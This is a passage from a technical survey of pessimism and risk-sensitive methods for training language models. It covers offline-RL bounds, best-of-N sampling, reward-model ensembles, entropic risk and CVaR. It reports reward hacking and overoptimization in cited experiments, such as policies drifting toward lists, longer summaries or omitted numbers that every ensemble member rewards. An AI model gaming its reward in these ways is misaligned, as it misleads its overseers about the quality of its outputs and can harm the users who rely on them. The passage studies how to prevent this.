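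The theorem applies to consequence forecasts only if the data come from the environment in which the policy will act. Records of real patients can meet this condition, but simulated futures meet it only if the forecaster is right. The bound also depends on how well the data cover the best response. If the best medical advice is new or unusual, Γ(y*) is large, and the theorem allows the policy to do much worse than that advice.

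### When more preference data do not help

Pessimism has a similar role when people compare responses instead of assigning values to outcomes. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response. The larger the difference in reward, the more likely a person is to prefer the better response. The usual method, maximum likelihood, finds the weights that make the observed preferences most probable. The pessimistic version uses a region of plausible weights around that estimate and values each policy at the lowest reward that any of them gives it. This value equals the estimated reward minus a margin, as before.

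They prove that maximum likelihood can fail however much data there is, with an example of four responses:

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Of the dataset's n comparisons, n − 1 are between responses 1 and 2, and one is between responses 2 and 3. Response 3 is one point better than response 2, but a person will prefer response 2 about 27% of the time. When that happens, maximum likelihood estimates that the first feature is good, and the policy chooses response 1 or 2, both at least one point worse than response 4. More comparisons between responses 1 and 2 cannot correct the mistake because both have the first feature, so the expected loss stays above 0.1 for every n.

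The pessimistic version gives responses 1 and 2 a large margin because a single comparison is weak evidence about the first feature. Response 4 differs from response 3 only in the second feature, which all the other comparisons measure. The loss now shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. As in the work of Jin and colleagues, the guarantee requires the data to cover the best policy's responses, but not those of other policies.

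This success depends on the choice of reference point. Comparisons give only differences in reward, so the margin has to be measured relative to one. Pessimism favors responses that resemble the reference point, which is safe only if that point is a reasonable choice. The proof uses a point with all features at zero, which here is response 3. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common features in the data, which here belong to response 2 because it appears in every comparison. Relative to response 2, responses 3 and 4 are the uncertain ones, so the pessimistic rule would choose response 1 or 2, which is the mistake it was supposed to prevent.

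The method is also hard to apply to a large neural network, because the theory assumes fixed features. Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to other kinds of reward model, but part of the error then remains however large n becomes. As a practical substitute, they suggest a penalty for moving away from the original policy, since this keeps the policy near responses that the data cover.

### Pessimism when choosing among samples

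The type of charge matters, according to Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. They study the choice among responses from a model that has already been trained. The standard method, best-of-N, draws N responses and returns the one with the highest score from a reward model. Let ε be the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on the reference policy's own responses. Let C measure how rare good responses are. For example, if the target is a single response that the reference policy gives 1% of the time, C is 100. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss of best-of-N is at most

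C/N + ε√N

Drawing more responses makes it more likely that one is good, which reduces C/N, but also that one has a badly inflated score, which increases ε√N. Huang and colleagues prove that this increase can actually occur. Even with the best choice of N, the loss can be proportional to ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method achieves a loss proportional to ε. Cutting the reward model's error to an eighth may therefore cut the loss only to a quarter.

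Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, gives each response the probability

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · max{0, (r̂(x, y) − τ)/β}

where π₀ is the reference policy, β controls the amount of caution, and τ is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm draws N responses, uses their scores to estimate τ, and then goes through them, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight. It returns the first one it accepts.

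Under inference-time pessimism, a response's probability increases linearly with its reward, while under a KL penalty it increases exponentially. Suppose the reward model gives 5 to every ordinary response and mistakenly gives 20 to one that the reference policy produces once in a million times. With β = 1, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies that response's odds by e^15, about 3.3 million, and produces it 77% of the time. Inference-time pessimism makes it only 16 times as likely as under the reference policy, or about once in 60,000 responses.

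The formula acts like a margin, although it contains no explicit one. It is the exact solution to maximizing reward minus a penalty called the χ² divergence, which is based on squared probability ratios. The reward model's average error on any policy's responses is at most ε√(1 + 2D), where D is that policy's χ² divergence from the reference. Penalizing D therefore discourages the policy from moving to where the reward model could be badly wrong. With a suitable β, the method's loss is within a constant factor of the best possible. With any fixed β, its guarantee does not get worse as N grows. Huang and colleagues note that a KL penalty can fail to match this result whatever its coefficient, so Zhu and colleagues' practical substitute does not always provide the protection their theory describes.

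The experiments show smaller benefits than the theory might suggest. Huang and colleagues tested the language model Phi-3-Mini on math and science questions with four reward models, and compared their method with best-of-N at N = 8,192. Some of the improvements in accuracy over the original model, in percent, were:

| Questions | Reward model | Inference-time pessimism | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
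| MMLU (math and chemistry) | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| MATH | Gemma, 2 billion | 18.4 | 15.4 |
| MATH | ArmoRM, 7 billion | 26.7 | 21.7 |
| MATH | Llama, 3 billion | 41.5 | 41.7 |
| GSM8K | ArmoRM, 7 billion | 12.4 | 13.1 |

The uncertainty is about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 to 6 points on the other two, so many of the differences are not statistically significant. The comparison also favors pessimism, because the researchers picked the best β for it but kept N fixed for best-of-N. Pessimism's clearest advantage is stability as N increases. With a weak reward model on GSM8K, its accuracy kept rising, while the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell. Huang and colleagues suspect that the gaps are small because each answer is either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-N does nearly as well as possible in such cases. The tests involve no rare, severe harms,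 so they provide little evidence about cases like the medical example.

### Pessimistic reward models

A developer can also build the caution into the reward model, so that the policy trains on its scores without a separate margin. Hahami and colleagues point to work by Xu and colleagues (2025) that fine-tunes a reward model to be pessimistic. The idea follows from taking the lowest reward among plausible reward functions. One way to approximate that minimum is to adjust the reward model r so as to minimize

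E_π[r] − E_π₀[r] + η · (misfit to the preference data)

where π is the current policy and η is a positive weight. The adjustment lowers the scores of whatever the policy currently favors, unless the preference data support them. In the example with four responses, lowering the weight of the first feature contradicts at most one comparison, so it costs almost nothing. Lowering the weight of the second feature could contradict hundreds. The coefficient η takes over the role of the confidence level, with smaller values giving more caution, but it no longer corresponds to a stated probability of being right.

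All these methods depend on measuring uncertainty well. Hahami and colleagues point out that an ordinary reward model returns a single number with no estimate of its error. One alternative that takes little compute is to treat only the weights in the model's last layer as uncertain, which gives a normal distribution over rewards in a single pass through the model. But the usual training data can distort that distribution. If 51% of people would prefer the winning response in one comparison and 99% would in another, the data may record both as plain wins, and the model cannot learn that the first was nearly a tie. Hahami and colleagues recommend recording how confident the annotators were and training with a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities.

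Another source of uncertainty is disagreement between models trained on different data. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* splits the preference data into parts and trains a policy directly on each, without a reward model. The combined policy gives a response a high probability only if all the separate policies do, after an adjustment that makes them comparable. When the numbers of prompts and responses are finite, the method's guarantee requires the data to cover only the policy it is compared against, whereas standard direct training needs coverage of every policy. The method also does not require the probability that the original model assigned to each response, which helps when the responses came from proprietary systems. It improved on standard direct training for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and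 also performed well with 34 billion. Generating an answer takes longer when the separate policies overlap little.

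## Penalties for disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of forecasters or reward models for the same task. Each member scores a response, and the reward falls when the scores differ. This penalty can provide a margin for forecaster error, which the futures predicted by a single forecaster cannot. It works better when the members make different mistakes.

### What the members have in common

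Developers usually build the ensemble by fine-tuning copies of one pretrained language model on the same preference data. The copies differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights of a new output layer and the order of the training examples. The members disagree where the preference data don't determine the answer and the prediction depends on the seed. A bias in the labels or a gap in the pretrained model's knowledge affects every member and may cause no disagreement.

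Most experiments with language models use ensembles of reward models, which score a text directly, although reinforcement learning researchers have also long used ensembles of models of an environment's dynamics. In an ensemble of consequence forecasters, each member first simulates possible futures for a response. A scorer then assigns each future a value, and the average of these values is that member's score. If all members share one scorer, their disagreement reflects uncertainty about the consequences but not about how to value them.

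The scores also need a common scale. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between responses to the same prompt, so one member may score every response to a prompt 3 points higher than another member and still rank them identically. The lowest score would then always come from the same member, and the spread would include a difference that doesn't affect the ranking. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, addressed this by adding a training term that pulls the two scores in each comparison toward a sum of zero. Forecasters that use a fixed scale, such as +10 for a benefit and −100 for an injury, avoid the problem.

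### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three aggregation rules for an ensemble:

- the mean of the members' scores
- the minimum, which they call worst-case optimization
- the mean minus λ times the variance, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimization

Suppose five forecasters assess the medical advice from the earlier example. They all score partial advice (response B) at 5. They score full advice (response A) at 10, 10, 10, 9 and −9. A is worth 10 − 110p when the injury rate is p, so these scores imply that three forecasters expect no injuries, the fourth expects a rate of about 1%, and the fifth about 17%.

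| Rule | A: full advice | B: partial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 5 |
| Minimum | −9 | 5 |
| Mean − 0.01 × variance | 5.4 | 5 |
| Mean − 0.1 × variance | 0.4 | 5 |

The formula of Coste and colleagues divides the sum of squared deviations, 282, by the number of members, five, which gives a variance of 56.4. A therefore falls below B once λ exceeds 1/56.4, or about 0.018. The usual sample variance divides by four instead, which gives 70.5 and lowers the threshold to about 0.014.

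These thresholds depend on the units of reward. If every value were ten times larger, the gap between A and B would grow tenfold and the variance a hundredfold, so the choice would flip at a λ of 0.0018. A λ that works for one reward model may therefore be far too large or too small for another. Some researchers instead subtract a multiple of the standard deviation, which has the same units as the reward. In this example, the choice would flip at a multiple of about 0.13 regardless of the reward's scale.

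The minimum has no coefficient to tune, and it does not overrate a response as long as at least one member does not overrate it. But a single member that underrates a good response can cause it to be rejected. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the median. A's median score is 10. The median protects against one member that overrates a response, but it also ignores one member that detects a harm the others missed.

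None of these rules helps if the fifth forecaster also fails to predict the harm. All five then score A at 10, so the variance is zero and A wins under every rule, whatever the value of λ. If each forecaster had an independent 20% chance of predicting the harm, all five would miss it about a third of the time. Forecasters trained on the same data tend to miss the same things, which raises that figure.

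### Early results with language models

Coste and colleagues borrowed the setup of Gao and colleagues, in which a "gold" reward model replaces human judges. The gold model, with 7 billion parameters, labeled the comparisons used to train reward models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and later scored the results. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters. Human annotators often disagree, so the researchers repeated the experiments with 25% of the labels deliberately wrong. Each ensemble had five members that differed only in their random seeds.

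They optimized against the ensembles with best-of-n, using up to 12,500 responses, and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy itself in small steps.

For best-of-n with the 44-million-parameter models, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Taking the minimum or penalizing variance showed no overoptimization in either case. Using the plain mean led to overoptimization with noisy labels, which is consistent with the mean having no penalty for disagreement, since one member that greatly overrates a response can pull it up.

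In PPO without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of only 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, stopping overoptimization required a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy improved much less.

The researchers also tracked the variance among the members' rewards during PPO. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% when the policy trained with a variance penalty (λ = 0.1). Optimizing the mean therefore moved the policy toward responses on which the members disagreed, and the penalty limited this shift. Ensembles of four members did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but adding a fifth member helped little.

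These conditions favored an ensemble because the wrong labels were random and therefore pushed different members in different directions. Human annotators can also make systematic mistakes, such as preferring confident answers, and those push every member the same way.

### One formula for the three rules

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from a single expression. Let p be the distribution of possible rewards for a response; for an ensemble, it gives each member's score equal probability. Now imagine an adversary who can replace p with a gloomier distribution Q, but pays β for each unit of KL divergence between them. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

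min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }

The adversary does best by multiplying the probability of each reward r by e^(−r/β), so that low rewards gain weight:

Q(r) = p(r) · e^(−r/β) / C, where C = E_p[e^(−r/β)]

It follows that log(Q/p) = −r/β − log C. Averaging this over Q gives KL(Q ‖ p) = −E_Q[r]/β − log C. When this goes back into the total, the two terms with E_Q[r] cancel, which leaves

effective reward = −β log E_p[e^(−r/β)]

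In finance, this quantity is called the entropic risk measure. For full advice with β = 10, the adversary raises the gloomy forecaster's weight from 20% to 62%, and the effective reward is 2.3.

A large β makes it expensive to depart from p, so the effective reward approaches the mean. As β shrinks toward zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, and the effective reward approaches the minimum. Between these limits, the formula expands into

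mean − variance/(2β) + (terms that depend on skewness and other features of the shape)

If the rewards are normally distributed, the extra terms are zero, and the formula is exactly the variance penalty of Coste and colleagues with λ = 1/(2β). For the five scores of A, the exact formula and this shortcut give the following values, using the variance of 56.4:

| β | Exact formula | Mean − variance/(2β) |
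|---|---|---|
| Very large | 6 | 6 |
| 50 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1 | −7.4 | −22.2 |
| Near zero | −9 | no lower limit |

With the exact formula, A falls below B when β drops under about 31.5.

In training, a reward r multiplies a response's odds by e^(r/β). With β = 10, the five members' rewards would multiply A's odds by 2.7, 2.7, 2.7, 2.5 and 0.4. Training on the mean reward multiplies the odds by the geometric mean of these numbers, 1.8. Training on the effective reward multiplies them by the harmonic mean, 1.3, which is lower because small values affect it more.

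The caution comes from assuming an adversary, not from uncertainty alone. Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian version that averages over the possible rewards with no adversary. Its formula, β log E_p[e^(r/β)], has the opposite signs, so disagreement makes a response more attractive, and A gets an effective reward of 7.9.

They propose λ = 1/(2β) as a principled default, with β taken from the KL penalty on the policy, so that the developer has one fewer number to tune. They note that β has two distinct roles, setting how far the policy may move from the reference and how far the adversary may move from p, but they use the same value for both for simplicity. Their paper contains no experiments, and the default can differ greatly from what worked in practice. Coste and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01, which would make the default λ 50, or 500 times the 0.1 they used during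 PPO. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a free λ may make up for a variance that doesn't match the real uncertainty.

### Where the variance shortcut fails

The shortcut goes wrong when the distribution is far from normal, as it is with a rare, severe harm. The 100 futures for A show how. (The spread there is outcome uncertainty, so the formula now expresses risk aversion instead of doubt about the forecaster, but the mathematics is the same.) With β = 50, the exact calculation is

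−50 · log(0.97 · e^(−0.2) + 0.03 · e^2) ≈ −0.8

The shortcut gives 6.7 − 352/100, or about 3.2, from the mean and variance of the same futures. The difference of 4 points arises because variance counts deviations above and below the mean equally, whereas A's largest deviations are all losses. Adding the next term of the expansion, which measures skewness, lowers the result to about 0.8, and adding the term after that lowers it to −0.4.

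Both values are below 5, so partial advice ranks higher under both the shortcut and the exact formula at β = 50. For β between about 104 and 135, however, full advice ranks higher under the shortcut but not under the exact formula.

At low values of β, the shortcut is instead too pessimistic. With β = 1, it gives A's futures a value of about −169, although the worst of them is worth −100. Hahami and colleagues point out that an ensemble's penalized score can likewise fall below the lowest score from any member, which no reweighting of the members could produce.

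The exact formula needs an accurate estimate of the low end of the distribution, and with few members its result tends to be too high. Five random draws from A's futures contain no injury 86% of the time, and both formulas then return 10. Even the variance is hard to estimate from so few values. For normally distributed scores, the typical relative error in the variance is √(2/(k − 1)), where k is the number of members. This error is about 71% with five members, and reducing it to 10% would take 201 members.

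Hahami and colleagues conclude that small ensembles should use the shortcut, because the higher-order terms it omits are even harder to estimate than the variance. This is sensible if the members' scores are roughly normal. If the concern is a rare injury, however, the omitted terms matter most, and five members are too few to estimate them. For heavy-tailed distributions, Hahami and colleagues suggest quantile-based rules, such as conditional value at risk.

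### Errors that every member makes

All these formulas take the members' disagreement as given. The main objection to ensembles is that members can agree and be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues studied this by varying how much the members had in common. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task. This gave 25 reward models for each task and size, in five groups that each shared a pretrained model.

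The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones agreed with human preferences 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But their choices often differed when they were used for optimization. When two of these models each chose the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 26% if they did not. Models that shared a pretrained model also shared some of their overestimates. The summaries that a model chose scored 2.88 with that model, 2.63 with models that had the same pretraining, and 2.35 with the others.

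The researchers then built ensembles of five. In some, the members had different pretraining seeds, and in others only the fine-tuning seeds differed. A larger reward model compared the best of 64 summaries with an ordinary response from the original policy. The single reward models won 85.3% of these comparisons on average. The ensembles won these percentages:

| Rule | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
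|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2 | 89.5 |
| Median | 86.7 | 88.9 |
| Minimum | 86.8 | 88.3 |

Every rule did better with different pretraining seeds than any rule did without them. The choice of rule mattered less, and the plain mean did best. The cautious rules did slightly better than the mean only for smaller reward models on this task. Overall, Eisenstein and colleagues judged the minimum worse than the alternatives.

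Reinforcement learning was a harder test of the ensembles. In a dialogue task with the smallest reward models, the researchers lowered the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.025. Quality, as scored by the larger reward model, fell from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model, from 1.50 to 0.04 with an ensemble of different fine-tuning seeds, and from 1.75 to 1.22 with an ensemble of different pretraining seeds. Both ensembles averaged their members' rewards. With the standard deviation subtracted from that average, the pretraining-seed ensemble's score fell further, to 0.64.

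Some failures persisted with every ensemble. About 8% of the dialogue responses in the preference data were lists, but after training on the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made mistakes easier to avoid. All the ensemble members rewarded these changes, so disagreement among them did not reveal the failures.

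Using human preference data, Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion than Coste and colleagues about whether ensembles can eliminate overoptimization. Their explanation is that ensembles tend to measure uncertainty well for examples that are hard to classify but similar to the training data. Ensembles underestimate uncertainty for examples far from that data, where the members may all extrapolate the same way, and optimization pushes the policy toward those distant examples.

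The loss of numbers from summaries is similar to the problem with medical advice. A vague answer avoids a visible error, so every forecaster may rate it highly. Adding forecasters from other developers could make the ensemble more varied, though different language models can also share errors.

### Cheaper and more varied members

Pretraining a language model five times is far too expensive for most developers, so researchers have looked for cheaper sources of variety. One is the adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while the original model stays frozen. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that ordinary adapters were too similar to one another to measure uncertainty well, so they stacked the members' weight matrices and added a training term that favors many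 independent directions in the stack. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the ensemble's trainable weights numbered only 1.25% of the model's.

Diversifying the adapters raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy only from 71.0% to 72.0% and hardly changed its calibration. The benefit was clearer during optimization. With ordinary adapters, the measured uncertainty rose sharply as soon as the policy began to move and then barely distinguished good responses from overoptimized ones, whereas with diversified adapters it rose gradually. A policy trained on the mean of the diversified ensemble still overoptimized. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation prevented this in the summarization task. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may be too harsh on good responses that differ slightly from the training data.

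An ensemble needs even fewer computing resources if its members share one model and differ only in the final linear layer. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which adapter ensembles worked better against reward hacking than this design did.

A Bayesian last layer, which treats only the final layer's weights as uncertain, does away with separate members. The reward is a weighted sum of features z that the language model computes from a prompt and response. In the version that *RewardUQ* (2026) uses, the standard deviation of the reward is

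u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), with H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + c · I

The sum runs over the comparisons in the data, z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected responses, I is the identity matrix, and c is a positive constant. The uncertainty is small if many comparisons varied the features that the response has. In Zhu and colleagues' example with four responses, with 101 comparisons and c = 1, the best response has a standard deviation of 1/√101, about 0.10, because 100 comparisons varied its feature. Response 2, which misled the ordinary method, has a standard deviation of 1/√2, about 0.71, because only one comparison varied its feature.

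The theory of pessimism requires this kind of margin. But the features are fixed, so if the language model produces the same features for a safe answer and for one that omits a vital warning, both get the same reward and the same uncertainty.

Training each member on separate data makes their errors more independent. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* does this by splitting the data among the members. With more members, it is less likely that all of them overrate a response by chance. The paper's guarantee requires at least 3.5 · log(XA²/δ) members, where X is the number of prompts, A is the number of possible responses, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. For 1,000 prompts, 100 responses and a 5% chance of failure, that is 67 members.

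Each member would then have only 1/67 of the data, and the error bound grows with the number of splits. The experiments used two or three members, and adding more made the results worse for two models with 7 billion parameters. With small ensembles, the method still beat its competitors. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with it won 76.1% of comparisons with its starting version, against 70.7% for a method with a χ² penalty. These results support the method in practice, but with far fewer members than the theorem would require for even a modest set of prompts and responses. Splitting the data also doesn't correct mistakes that annotators make consistently, since these appear in every part.

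### Which estimates are calibrated

*RewardUQ* compared four ways to measure a reward model's uncertainty: 20 small output networks on top of a frozen language model, eight adapters, a Bayesian last layer, and dropout, which repeatedly switches off random parts of the network. The researchers trained on three preference datasets, started from models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters (only up to 4 billion for adapters and dropout), and evaluated the results on RewardBench.

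A model is calibrated if, for example, responses with a predicted 70% chance of winning do win about 70% of the time. The four methods were similarly calibrated. For the two models that the researchers examined most closely, the predicted probabilities were off by less than 0.1 on average, and the confidence bounds by less than 0.01. The clearest exception was the ensemble of output networks on a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters, whose bounds became much less reliable.

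The low error of the bounds can be misleading. The measure counts only how far the true frequency falls outside them, so a method can do well by making its bounds very wide. The researchers therefore also used a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident mistakes. The Bayesian last layer had the best score in most settings, but it trailed the ensemble of output networks on one of the three datasets. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered more than the method. Methods that keep the language model frozen gained most from starting with one already tuned to predict preferences.

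The comparison did not include reinforcement learning, so it does not show whether these estimates remain reliable once a policy optimizes against them. The reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues had also looked similar on ordinary test data. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) includes policy training. It uses conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from a model's errors on held-out examples, and then adjusts how strongly each reward influences training. On three datasets, this reduced reward hacking compared with standard training and with methods that ignore uncertainty. The intervals may be too narrow for responses that differ greatly from the held-out examples.

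Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, look for a reward model's errors in the policy's behavior instead. During training, a language model periodically reads the policy's responses and writes penalties for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage. A judge then applies the penalties to every response. In clinical counseling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone eventually lowered scores on external benchmarks. With the penalties, training could continue for longer and produced better results, even after the researchers retrained the reward model on the habits they found. This method could catch a habit that every member of an ensemble rewards, as long as the habit is visible in the text, but harm that occurs only after someone follows the advice may not be visible there.

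## Conditional value at risk and other tail measures

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes, so good results outside that fraction cannot offset bad ones inside it. If all the forecasters agree that full medical advice will seriously injure 3 users in 100, a penalty for disagreement is zero, but CVaR still lowers the score.

### The worst tenth of the futures

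Full advice (response A) has 97 futures worth +10 and 3 worth −100. With α = 0.10, the worst ten futures are the three injuries and seven of the good outcomes:

CVaR = (3 × (−100) + 7 × 10) / 10 = −23

Partial advice (response B) is worth 5 in every future, so its CVaR is 5 and it scores higher than full advice. If a policy starts out equally likely to give either response and trains on these scores with β = 10, it gives full advice about 6% of the time, compared with 54% when it trains on the means.

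The choice of α moves A's score all the way from its mean to its worst outcome:

| α | CVaR of A | CVaR of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 5 |
| 0.66 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 3.4 | 5 |
| 0.10 | −23 | 5 |
| 0.05 | −56 | 5 |
| 0.03 or less | −100 | 5 |

If the injury rate p is no more than α, A's CVaR is 10 − 110 · p/α. This is the ordinary mean with the injury rate divided by α, so a 3% risk counts as 30% when α is 0.10. At that setting, A beats B only if fewer than about 0.45% of users suffer the injury, compared with about 4.5% under the ordinary mean.

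Value at risk (VaR) is the cutoff at which the tail begins. It is the lowest value z for which at least a fraction α of the outcomes are z or worse. For A at α = 0.10, VaR is 10, because only 3% of the futures are worse than 10. It would still be 10 if each injury were worth −1,000,000.

Papers often define CVaR as the average of all outcomes at or below the VaR. That works for smooth distributions but not here, since all of A's futures are at or below 10 and their average is 6.7. A formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000 avoids the problem. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, give it in a form suited to rewards:

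CVaR = max over η of { η − (1/α) · E[max(0, η − Z)] }

Here Z is the uncertain value and η is a candidate cutoff. The expression takes η and subtracts the average shortfall below it, multiplied by 1/α. For A at α = 0.10, it equals −26.5 when η = 5, −23 when η = 10, and −113 when η = 20. The maximum is at η = 10, which is the VaR. For a fixed η the expression is an average over samples, so standard training methods can optimize it.

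### Why a quantile is not coherent

A risk measure is coherent if it meets four conditions, stated here in terms of scores. An option that turns out better in every case must not score lower. Adding a constant to every outcome must add that constant to the score, and multiplying every outcome by a positive number must multiply the score by that number. When the outcomes of two options are added together, the result must score at least the sum of their separate scores, so combining risks never lowers their total score.

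*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) notes that VaR is not coherent. It fails the fourth condition. Suppose two users independently receive full advice. With α = 0.05, the VaR of each answer is 10, because the 3% risk is smaller than α. But the chance that at least one of the two users is injured is 5.9%, so the VaR of the total is −90 instead of 20, the sum of the two separate VaRs. A developer who uses VaR to approve answers one at a time can therefore build up a total risk that is unacceptable by the same measure.

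The CVaR is −56 for each answer, which sums to −112, but it is −92 for the two answers' combined total. The CVaR of the total can never be lower than the sum of the separate CVaRs, because in the worst 5% of cases for the total, each answer's average is at least as high as its average over its own worst 5%.

Like other coherent measures, CVaR equals the mean under the worst permitted reweighting of the outcomes. For CVaR, a reweighting can multiply each outcome's probability by at most 1/α. (The adversary in the entropic formula has no such limit but incurs a penalty proportional to the KL divergence.) At α = 0.10, the worst reweighting of A raises the probability of injury from 3% to 30%, and the mean becomes 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23.

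The same factor magnifies the forecaster's mistakes. If it wrongly predicts one more injury among A's 100 futures, the mean falls by 1.1 and the CVaR by 11. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) identifies this problem in rewards learned from human preferences, where someone may have tampered with the labels.

### Futures, responses or prompts

The protection CVaR gives depends on which outcomes make up the tail. For advice with uncertain consequences, the natural choice is the simulated futures of a single response. The reward for a response is then the CVaR of those futures, as in the calculation above, and training maximizes the average of these rewards.

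Training methods for language models usually define the tail differently. Liu and colleagues score each response that a policy might give to a prompt, and the worst-scoring responses form the tail. This guards against a policy that usually answers well but occasionally produces something toxic. It does not protect users from a response that has a good average score but in rare cases leads to a bad outcome.

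Suppose a policy gives full and partial advice equally often, and the reward for each is its mean, 6.7 for full advice and 5 for partial advice. The worst 10% of its responses are then all partial advice, so maximizing CVaR over responses moves the policy toward full advice. Once the policy always gives full advice, every response scores 6.7 and the rewards have no bad tail, although 3% of users are still injured.

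A developer could make the tail include the injuries again by scoring each response on one randomly drawn future instead of the average. A policy that always gave full advice would then receive scores of +10 and −100, and its CVaR at α = 0.10 would be −23. None of the language-model experiments described below tests this.

The tail can also be taken over prompts, so that training concentrates on the questions the policy handles worst. This helps if better answers to those questions exist, but questions with no good answer may fill the tail and use up training that could have improved other answers.

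### Risk-averse training on difficult prompts

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) adapts CVaR to reinforcement learning from human feedback. The method starts from a model already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text. In each iteration, the model completes a batch of prompts, a fixed reward model scores the completions, and the algorithm updates the policy using only the lowest-scoring completions, with the usual KL penalty.

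Training on failures alone from the start would give the policy few examples of success. The algorithm therefore begins with the whole batch and gradually discards the best completions until only the worst fraction α remains. For example, with α = 0.4, batches of 100 and a schedule that runs from iteration 30 to 95, the policy would train on all 100 completions at first, about 70 halfway through the schedule, and the worst 40 from iteration 95 onward.

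Liu and colleagues describe this method as taking the tail of the responses to each prompt. But the published algorithm ranks completions of different prompts against each other, so the completion of an unusually hostile prompt is likely to fall in the tail whatever the policy does.

The tests asked models to continue a film review positively or to continue a text without toxicity. Chaudhary and colleagues reported average scores on the most negative or toxic prompts, with higher scores better:

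| Model and task | Standard training | Risk-averse training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, film reviews | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| GPT-2, Jigsaw comments | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| GPT-2, RealToxicityPrompts | 2.56 | 2.83 |
| GPT-J, film reviews | −1.51 | −1.11 |

The GPT-2 figures are averages over three training runs. The improvement on the two toxicity tasks is several times the variation between runs, but on film reviews the variation is nearly as large as the improvement. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, had only one run.

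Fluency fell slightly. On film reviews, GPT-2's perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a sample of good text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

These scores are averages over difficult prompts, not over the worst completions, so they do not measure how often the model still produced something very bad. The risk-averse model also did better than the standard one across all prompts, which would not happen if it had only traded average quality for safety. Part of the benefit probably came from training more on prompts where the model had more room to improve.

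### One policy for many risk levels

A model trained this way has a fixed α. Liu and colleagues instead train one policy that receives α along with the prompt, so that the operator can choose the degree of caution when using it. They use the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula in place of a ranking. Each round of training has these steps:

1. Draw eight prompts and assign each a risk level from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.
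2. Generate 32 responses to each prompt at its assigned level.
3. Give each response y to a prompt x the score G = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x, α)/π₀(y|x)), which is its reward minus the KL charge.
4. Use a small neural network to predict the cutoff η for that prompt and risk level.
5. Convert each score to u = η − (1/α) · max(0, η − G).
6. Raise the predicted cutoff if fewer than a fraction α of the responses fall at or below it, and lower the cutoff if more do.
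7. Update the policy to make responses with higher u more likely, with a small correction for the KL charge.

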